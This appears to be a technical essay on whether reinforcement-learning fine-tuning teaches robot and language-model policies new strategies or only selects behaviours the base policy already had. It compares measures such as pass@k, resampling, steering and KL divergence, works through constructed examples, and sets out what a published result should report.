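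Sampling settings can also hide a behaviour. Language-model tests often use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If π0 gives two options probabilities of 99% and 1%, this temperature reduces the rarer one to about 0.05%, and top-p then removes it.

When a behaviour takes many steps, researchers can start π0 partway through one of π's rollouts. If the behaviour needs ten choices in a row and π0 makes each one with probability 0.2, complete runs will almost never occur. But if a simulator can return to the state before each choice, drawing 20 samples from each of the ten states gives an 89% chance of seeing every right choice at least once. Seeing all ten would show that π0 can make each choice when started from the state before it.

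### The dispute over reasoning in language models

Resampling became prominent in 2025 through a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to reason. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct, averaged over many questions. To estimate it, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

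1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With three correct answers among 1,000, the estimate for k = 100 is 27%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared base models with versions fine-tuned on problems whose answers a program can check. The fine-tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned models' abilities are bounded by those of their base models.

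Such a crossing is good evidence that fine-tuning removed some abilities, but weak evidence that it added none. Suppose π0 has a 5% success rate on each of ten problems, while π always solves seven and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, π solves 70% and π0 solves 5%. π0 is ahead from 24 attempts onwards. The curves would look the same if π solved one of its seven problems by a completely new method.

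In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared base and fine-tuned models question by question. They count a question as in a model's "empirical support" if at least one of n sampled answers passes the checker, so support depends on the sampling budget. They tested one fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and its base model on about 3,400 questions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 questions, only the base model solved 175, only the fine-tuned model solved 48, and neither solved 793.

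Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of two batches of 8,192 answers will contain a correct answer. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is strong evidence of a net loss. It is weaker evidence that all 48 gains are real. Comparing a second batch from the base model with the first would show how many gains to expect by chance.

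Wu and colleagues also prove that exact reweighting could not cause such losses. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts cannot fall. The losses must come from some departure from exact reweighting in real training, such as updates for one question changing the answers to another.

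On some puzzles, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the budget. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by the base model, then by an earlier version of the same fine-tuned model.

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 6%, 98% | 48%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0%, 88% | 4%, 100% | 41%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
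| Planning how to move boxes | 2%, 10% | 10%, 24% | 25%, 37% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 16%, 30% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to solve dice problems, but the base model solves them all when given 8,192. On the box puzzles, the fine-tuned model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have become better at combining steps the base model could already perform separately, or at writing answers in the required format. They had to change the prompts and the way they extracted answers because the checker often rejected the base model's formatting. A robot test could have the same problem if its success detector requires the arm to let go of the object and π0 often holds on to it.

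The other main objection is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

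The evidence on whether base models succeed by guessing is mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* includes a manual check of the hardest school-level problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one fully correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the fine-tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not account for all of the base models' successes.

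Wen and colleagues also prove that their kind of training favours correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest do so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.27, so correct reasoning scores 0.63 above average and faulty reasoning 0.07 below, and training makes correct reasoning more common. But the proof assumes that the model already produces some correct reasoning, so it is compatible with the selection view.

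Supervised training may add more than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method and used 256 attempts per question. On Minerva, supervised training gained 28 questions and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34.

For the models tested, these results rule out the strongest claims on both sides. Many apparent gains disappear with more samples from the base model, but some remain at the largest sample counts anyone tried. Most of the models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give different results.

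### Repeated attempts by agents

Hamid and colleagues applied pass@k to agents that move through an environment in their BabyAI experiments. At large k, agents fine-tuned with REINFORCE or PPO did worse than the pretrained agent, even though they were tested on the same combinations of layout and instruction used in fine-tuning.

Their alternative, polychromic PPO, scores runs in sets of four. The score is the average reward multiplied by the share of different routes in the set, where routes count as different if they visit different sets of rooms. If two runs get a reward of 1, two get 0, and the set contains three different routes, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If all four runs succeed by the same route, the score is zero. Every run in a set gets the same credit, so training can reinforce a failed run that took a different route.

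The method gets comparable sets by returning the environment to selected states and starting eight new runs from each. The number of combinations solved kept rising until about 80 attempts, while the ordinary methods levelled off after about 20. The method preserved variety without giving up reliability, as average success on tasks that involve going to a named object rose from 34% to 80%, compared with 46% for ordinary PPO.

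These tests still count solved combinations rather than strategies, so an agent that learns a new route to a ball it could already reach does not improve its pass@k.

For robot policies, the main obstacle is time. At two minutes a trial, 3,000 real runs would take 100 hours, so large numbers of trials are practical mainly in simulation.

### Steering the frozen policy

Steering replaces repeated random draws with a search. In diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), developed by Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, π0 stays frozen and a small second network outputs the noise vector that π0 converts into a robot action. Reinforcement learning treats π0 as part of the environment and trains the small network to make noise vectors that lead to success more likely. On real robots, this sometimes raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

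Every action came from the unchanged π0, so success shows that π0 could already produce the actions needed. This was true of the three-job sequence in Longhini and colleagues' kitchen task, which would have looked new if it had been tested only by resampling.

But π0 may produce a behaviour only from noise that it would almost never receive. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues note that in normalising flows, an older kind of generative model, the conversion from noise to action is reversible. Every action, however unlikely, can therefore come from some noise. Diffusion policies don't guarantee this, so successful steering is more informative for them.

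Researchers can check whether the noise chosen by steering is typical of ordinary sampling. For an action chunk of 28 numbers, the squared length of Gaussian noise exceeds 100 only about once in two billion draws. If steering works only with noise that long, the behaviour is outside π0's effective support. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* limits how far the noise can move from its usual distribution, so success with it would be better evidence about what π0 does in ordinary use.

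Steering can produce a very improbable run even if the noise at each step looks ordinary. If it always picks from the half of the noise that moves the arm right, each choice is unremarkable, but 50 in a row are as improbable as a 50-step random walk that always steps right. The steering network coordinates the steps. A single fixed noise vector, like the one Patil, Biza and colleagues found, cannot adapt to the situation, so it gives stronger evidence that the whole behaviour is already in π0.

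A failure to steer the policy is harder to interpret, because steering also requires training. DSRL trains one network to choose the noise and two to ten more to estimate its value, and the results depend on their settings. Patil, Biza and colleagues report that DSRL fails when applied directly to the large action spaces of vision-language-action models. The usual workaround repeats the same noise for every action in a chunk, so the search covers only a small part of what π0 can produce.

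Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *OGPO* that steering learns quickly when the base policy already covers good actions but struggles to find new behaviour. Their method changes all the policy's weights. It trains networks to estimate the value of actions from stored experience, generates many candidate actions for each stored state without moving the robot, and makes those with higher estimated values more likely. They report that it brought poor cloned policies to nearly full success and far outperformed steering.

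A gap like this could mean that no steering could have produced the necessary actions, or that full fine-tuning was easier to optimise. To tell which, researchers could first try to steer π0 towards a rare behaviour that resampling has already found. If that also fails, the problem is probably the training method. They could also search, without using rewards, for noise that makes π0 reproduce each action in one of π's recorded rollouts.

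Sometimes π0 can produce the right action, but not in the situation that calls for it. In *TMRL*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a cloned policy's range of actions can collapse in unfamiliar situations, and steering then cannot reach the best action, however well the steering is trained. To prevent this, they add varying amounts of noise to the policy's observations and instructions during pretraining. With a little noise, the policy also draws on actions from similar situations, and with the maximum, it ignores the situation and draws on every action in the training data.

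During fine-tuning, a second network learns how much noise to add at each moment. On real robots, the method learned manipulation tasks in under an hour, while the comparison method almost never succeeded. This suggests that useful actions can be present in a policy but tied to the wrong situations. But the method requires a specially pretrained policy, so it can't test an existing π0.

### Changing the number of demonstrations

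Another approach is to change what π0 learns before reinforcement learning. Li, Zuo and colleagues prepared three versions of their vision-language-action model, using 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of each of five simulated tasks. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three, and the table gives success rates before and after.

| Task | No demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
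|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a pot | 0% → 0% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 0% → 0% | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 0% → 0% | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Put a phone on a stand | 0% → 0% | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 0% → 0% | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |
| Average | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 25.4% | 28.2% → 50.4% |

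The zeros follow from how the training works. It compares eight attempts from the same scene and discards the group if all eight fail, so a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. About 91% of groups would contain no success at a success rate of 1.2%, compared with 43% at a success rate of 10%. This may explain why the bottle task improved so little with 100 demonstrations.

The starting success rate doesn't fully explain how much a policy improves. With 100 demonstrations, the phone task started slightly ahead of the can task but gained only 8.7 points, compared with 42.2 for the can task. The kind of successes a policy starts with, or the number of easy improvements available, may matter as much as how often it succeeds at the start.

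One demonstration of each task can be enough for reinforcement learning to start from. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the original model never succeeded. After learning from one demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 48.9% of tests on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. With 50 demonstrations of each task, it reached 99.1% after reinforcement learning. On the longest tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the model trained on one demonstration of each task from 17.3% to 91.7%.

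These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning with a reward only for success needs some initial successes, but they don't show that it needs an example of the strategy it ends up using. A policy might get its first successes by grasping and later discover pushing. The model with no demonstrations had no way of doing the task, and may also have lacked basic control of the two-armed robot. A reward for partial progress, such as touching the can, might have given it something to learn from.

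Li, Zuo and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on nine tasks from a set of ten, leaving one out. In one case, success on the omitted task rose from 43.3% to 71.8%, though training never rewarded an attempt at it. This is evidence against the simple version of the selection view, in which training strengthens only the runs it rewards. But the starting model already succeeded fairly often, and it had probably learned from one demonstration of the omitted task.

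### Withholding one strategy

A stronger test would remove a single known strategy from the demonstrations and keep everything else the same. Suppose people have shown the cup-clearing arm both a left-hand and a right-hand grip. Researchers could train one base policy on both grips and another on the same number of demonstrations using only the left-hand grip, then fine-tune both policies in the same way, with a somewhat higher reward for the right-hand grip.

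The left-hand grip must still earn some reward. If only the right-hand grip earned reward, the policy that had never been trained on that grip might have no successes to learn from, as in the experiment with no demonstrations.

| Policy trained on both grips | Policy trained on the left-hand grip only | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand grip becomes common | Right-hand grip never appears | Fine-tuning needed the demonstrations |
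| Right-hand grip becomes common | Right-hand grip becomes common | Fine-tuning can reach the grip without demonstrations of it |
| Right-hand grip never appears | Right-hand grip never appears | The reward or the training was too weak to test the question |

If the grip becomes common in both policies after fine-tuning, researchers still have to rule out that the second base policy could already produce it. Removing a strategy from the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the cloned policy lacks it. A large robot model's earlier training data, for example, may have included the withheld grip. A small network trained only on the chosen demonstrations avoids that problem, and researchers can then use resampling and steering to test, before fine-tuning, whether it can already produce the grip.

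Researchers should also save every training rollout. If the withheld grip appears in the first few batches, the base policy could probably already produce it. If it appears only after thousands of updates, they can resample the checkpoints in between to see whether it developed from another behaviour. Replacing one, ten or 100 of the other pretraining demonstrations with demonstrations of the grip would show how many are needed for the grip to emerge in fine-tuning.

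The result might also depend on which strategy is tested. A right-hand grip is nearly a mirror image of a left-hand one, so a network might generalise to it easily. Pushing the cup would be a harder test.

Hamid and colleagues used a similar design in one task. They pretrained an agent on data containing only some of the triangles in a graph (a network of points and lines), then had it name triangles in that graph. They counted the valid triangles it named that were absent from the pretraining data. Ordinary PPO increased the share of valid answers but produced fewer of these new triangles than the pretrained agent did, while polychromic PPO produced more.

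The pretrained agent must already have produced some new triangles, since PPO could reduce their number. Polychromic PPO may therefore have helped the agent find more of them with an ability it already had. The data also left out individual triangles rather than a whole method of finding them, so the task tests whether fine-tuning finds more solutions of a familiar kind, which is easier than finding a new strategy.

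## Why the measures reach opposite verdicts on the same policy

Likelihood, coverage, divergence, clustering and resampling can give different answers about the same fine-tuned policy. On the third view of the dispute, we should expect this, because the mode-selection claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the reference, the threshold and the level of description. The reference is what we compare π with, such as the demonstrations or π0's rollouts. The level of description is the rule that sorts trajectories into modes.

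### The case for the third view, and a reply

Some choices make the claim trivially true. If all trajectories are counted as one mode, no fine-tuning can add another. If the threshold is zero and π0 gives every action some probability, no action lies outside its support. Wu and colleagues point out for language models that training can then only move an answer from a negligible probability to a noticeable one.

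Other choices make the claim false for almost any policy. Suppose π0 passes an obstacle on the left in 60% of runs, π does so in every run, and the threshold is 1%. We can pick out a narrow band of left-hand paths that makes up 0.9% of π0's runs and 1.5% of π's. If this band counts as a mode, fine-tuning has added one, even though π seems only to have lost behaviour.

This construction works for any two policies that differ, at any threshold between 0 and 1, as long as their trajectories vary continuously. We start with the trajectories that π favours most and add others until the collection's probability under π0 is just below the threshold. Its probability under π can then exceed the threshold. More data would not help, because extra rollouts measure the size of the band more precisely without showing whether it should count as a mode. This is the best argument for the third view.

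The obvious reply is that nobody would call that band a strategy. "Tall" has no exact boundary either, but some people are tall wherever we sensibly draw it. Similarly, some changes in behaviour count as new under every grouping rule that suits the purpose. For example, a robot that always went round an obstacle might start to push it off the table. A rule that groups pushing the obstacle with passing it on the left would be useless to anyone who cares about the obstacle.

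A defender of the third view can accept this and say that such clear cases are rare. That is a much weaker position, because it replaces a claim about definitions with an empirical claim about how often fine-tuning produces them.

### Four policies and one obstacle

A constructed example shows which cases are clear. An arm takes 50 steps to pass an obstacle and advances 1 cm at each. At the start of a run, π0 chooses to pass on the left (60%), on the right (39.9%) or over the top (0.1%). Its sideways position then varies independently at each step around the middle of the route, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The routes are too far apart to overlap. Four fine-tuned policies have the same sideways noise:

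- A always goes left.
- B always goes over the top.
- C always goes left, but 3 cm to one side of π0's usual path.
- D pushes the obstacle away and moves through the space where it stood, which π0 never does.

The table assumes 10,000 recorded base rollouts, ten of which go over the top. The likelihood row uses a threshold that flags the least likely 1% of π0's rollouts.

| Measure | A: left | B: over | C: left, shifted | D: push |
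|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts flagged by likelihood | 1% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Visits in new cells, 20 cm wide | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Visits in new cells, 1 cm wide | 0% | 11% | 13% | 100% |
| KL(π\|\|π0), whole rollouts | 0.5 | 6.9 | 225.5 | infinite |
| KL(π\|\|π0), single visits | 0.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 | infinite |
| KL(π0\|\|π) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Strategy | Old | Old but rare | Old | New |

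Policy C shows that a divergence and a list of strategies can give very different results. Its shift adds 3²/2 = 4.5 nats at each step, or 225 over the run, and always choosing left adds another 0.5. By this measure, C is more than 30 times as far from π0 as B is, although C takes π0's most common route and B takes one that π0 uses once in 1,000 runs.

The order of B and C reverses if the KL divergence compares single visits instead of whole rollouts. A visit contains only one position, so C's shift counts once and C's divergence falls to 5.0, below B's 6.9. If researchers record only the route, the shift disappears and C scores 0.5, the same as A.

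Whether the shift matters depends on the purpose. An inspector can ignore it when they want a list of routes, but not when they have put a glass 4 cm from the usual path.

Policy B is the hardest case to classify. Its rollouts score about 6 nats lower than π0's on average, but sideways noise alone makes π0's scores vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so the threshold flags only 9% of B's rollouts. With 1 cm cells, B and C have nearly the same share of new visits, but B fills gaps left by the ten base rollouts that go over the top, while C drifts past the edge of a well-covered route.

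With only 1,000 base rollouts, there is a 37% chance that none would go over the top. All of B's visits beside the obstacle would then be in new cells, even if the cells were 20 cm wide. B also violates the mode-selection claim at a threshold of 1% but not at 0.05%. The third view is right about B, because the two policies' behaviour doesn't determine which threshold to use.

It is wrong about D. Likelihood, coverage at both cell sizes, KL(π||π0) and the list of strategies all put the push outside π0's behaviour at any threshold. The example assumes that π0 never pushes, which no real test can establish. But 10,000 rollouts without a push would put π0's rate of pushing below about 0.03%, and few people would want a lower threshold.

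### Which way round the KL divergence goes

KL(π0||π) is infinite for all four policies because they have stopped using the right-hand route. It therefore can't distinguish A, which does nothing new, from D.

Each direction barely responds to one kind of change. If π drops modes that made up a share q of π0's runs and keeps the rest in proportion, then

KL(π||π0) = −ln(1 − q).

Policy A has dropped 40% of π0's behaviour at a cost of 0.5 nats. Dropping 99% would cost only 4.6, still less than B's divergence. In the other direction, if π adds a new mode with share δ and shrinks the old ones in proportion, then

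KL(π0||π) = −ln(1 − δ),

so a new strategy that takes over half of all runs costs only 0.7 nats.

A tiny change in the policy can also make the infinite values finite. If A still went right once in a million runs and over the top once in a billion, KL(π0||A) would be 4.9 nats. But 1,000 rollouts from A would almost certainly look the same as 1,000 from a policy that always goes left.

Machine-learning papers usually call KL(π||π0) the reverse KL and KL(π0||π) the forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the two as penalties when training language models to reason. The reverse penalty led to a single style of solution, while the forward penalty preserved several. Models trained with the reverse penalty, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

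The exact optimum under a reverse KL penalty keeps equally rewarded solutions in the ratio they had under π0. It therefore doesn't support the strong claim by Li, Zhou and colleagues that the reverse KL pushes models towards one solution. Policy A suggests the milder explanation that the penalty increases so little when a mode is lost that it does little to prevent the loss.

One method applies the forward KL penalty only to problems that the base model almost always solves, and doesn't restrict training on harder ones. A small forward KL on the easy problems would show that the model had kept its old solutions, but not whether it had learned something new on the hard problems.

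### Goals turned by 45 degrees

Both sides of the dispute can find support in an experiment by Longhini and colleagues. An agent starts at the centre of a flat space and moves in small steps towards any of four goals. The pretrained policy, π0, learned from demonstrations that headed for each goal. The researchers then rotated the goals around the centre by 22.5 or 45 degrees and fine-tuned π0 to reach the new positions. If the goals are evenly spaced, the larger rotation puts each new goal midway between two old ones.

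The table gives averages over three training runs for the 45-degree turn. The regulariser is the extra reward that Longhini and colleagues use to keep different behaviours distinguishable.

| Method | Success | Goals solved, out of 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 33% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DPPO | 100% | 1.67 | 0.02 |
| DPPO, 10 denoising steps tuned | 32% | 0 | 0.60 |
| DPPO with the regulariser | 100% | 3 | 0.74 |
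| Residual with the regulariser | 100% | 4 | 0.94 |

DPPO reached a goal in every rollout, and the demonstrations had not ended at any of these goals. If a mode is a place where runs end, fine-tuning added modes and the mode-selection claim is false. The claim is true if a mode is one of four general directions, because fine-tuning added none and lost more than half of them. Longhini and colleagues give no success rate for π0 at the turned goals, so we don't know how much fine-tuning raised it.

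The size of the loss also depends on the measure. DPPO solved 1.67 goals on average, but its entropy of 0.02 is equivalent to using about 1.03 goals equally often. Both figures can be right if some runs reached a second goal in less than 1% of rollouts, because even a rarely used goal can count as solved.

The version of DPPO that tuned ten denoising steps showed the opposite pattern. Its entropy of 0.60 suggests that it kept much more of π0's variety, but it solved no goals and failed in about two thirds of its rollouts. Entropy measures how spread out the rollouts are, whether or not they succeed.

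The residual method with the regulariser solved all four turned goals and used them almost equally, so reaching new places did not require losing directions.

For steering, the success rate is 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run at 100% and two at 0% would give both figures and would also fit the average of 0.33 goals solved, so it may be that no single run had a success rate near 33%.

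If that is what happened, the successful run matters more than the average, because it shows that the frozen π0 could already produce the actions needed to reach a turned goal. It might have alternated between steps towards the two neighbouring old goals, reaching a new place with familiar moves. Someone who had trained only one of the other two policies might have concluded that π0 could not reach the goal.

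Steering with the regulariser also averaged a 33% success rate, and Longhini and colleagues conclude that π0 itself needs further fine-tuning here. The uneven results suggest that unreliable training was at least part of the problem. After the smaller turn, steering alone succeeded in every run, but at only one goal per run.

### How pushcut scores

Pushcut, the pushing behaviour that Li, Zuo and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning, is the best-known example of a robot learning an apparently new strategy. But only one of the relevant scores has been published.

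| Measure | Result for the push | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, compared with the demonstrations | New | Yes |
| Strategy, compared with π0's rollouts | Unknown | No |
| Likelihood under π0 | Unknown, though exact scoring is possible | No |
| Coverage of hand positions | Probably old for much of the path | No |
| Coverage that also records how the can moves | New unless π0 sometimes slides the can | No |
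| KL(π\|\|π0) over visits | Depends on how often π0 pushes | No |
| KL(π0\|\|π) over visits | Large if π has almost stopped grasping | No |
| Repeated sampling of π0 | Unknown | No |

The entries for coverage are guesses based on how the task works. A pushing hand has to approach the can much as a grasping hand does, so hand positions alone might show little change until the can starts to move. Adding the can's height and speed would distinguish a can sliding along the table from one the robot carries.

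Likelihood would be easy to compute because the model outputs actions as discrete tokens, but small differences would add up over a rollout. The can task takes 151 steps on average. If each step records six joints and a gripper for each of two arms, a rollout contains about 2,100 numbers. An average drop of 0.01 nats per number would lower the rollout's log-likelihood under π0 by about 21 nats. Even π's ordinary grasps might therefore look very unlikely, so researchers should compare the scores of its pushes with those of its grasps.

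The score also depends on the sampling temperature. A push could be impossible for π0 under the greedy sampling used in the tests but only rare at the higher temperature used in the training runs.

In one published result, the version of the model that saw no demonstrations of the can task never completed it, even during reinforcement learning. So the model's earlier robot data alone were not enough to produce a successful push, though they might have contributed to one once the demonstrations had taught the model to control its arms.

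Li, Zuo and colleagues present pushcut as discovery, but their explanation of how it arose would also fit the selection view. They write that training reinforces effective behaviours while "less efficient ones are gradually eliminated". Both descriptions could be accurate if π0 occasionally nudged a can towards the pot and training turned the nudge into a reliable push. People would then disagree about whether the nudge and the push belong to the same mode, and a better likelihood score would not settle the disagreement.

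### What a result has to state

A few choices produce most of these conflicts, and a published result should state each of them.

- The reference determines what counts as old, and the stage of training matters too. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the number of questions a model could solve on two mathematics benchmarks rose partway through training and ended below where it began, so the choice of checkpoint could turn a gain into a loss.

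- The threshold and the number of base rollouts decide cases like policy B. A result should give both, along with the sampling temperature and the score that a fresh batch of π0's rollouts would get.

- The level of description decides cases like policy C and the turned goals. Wu and colleagues found that some fine-tuned language models became less predictable from word to word while their final answers became less varied. A study of words would report more variety and a study of answers would report less.

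- Scores for single steps, single visits and whole rollouts can rank policies differently. Wu and colleagues measured how predictable the base model found reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its perplexity was 1.17 on Olympiad questions that only the base model solved and 1.41 on the few that only the fine-tuned model solved. Both values look low, but over 1,000 tokens the gap amounts to about 187 nats.

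- Gains and losses need separate figures, because a total can hide both. On one set of language questions, a base model and its fine-tuned version each solved 12, but only ten were the same. With numbers this small, the two gains and two losses could be due to chance, but the unchanged total would have hidden real ones just as well.

Researchers should also fix the sorting rule before anyone looks at π's rollouts. Otherwise they can, perhaps without meaning to, find a band of trajectories that makes almost any fine-tuned policy look new.

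An adequate result for pushcut could fit in a few lines. With made-up numbers, it might read: "We counted a run as a push if the can reached the pot without leaving the table. The fine-tuned policy pushed in 400 of 1,000 runs and grasped in the other 600. The cloned policy, sampled at the same temperature from the same starting scenes, never pushed in 10,000 runs, so its push rate is probably below 0.03%." Readers who define a push differently or prefer a different threshold could then reach their own verdict from the same data.
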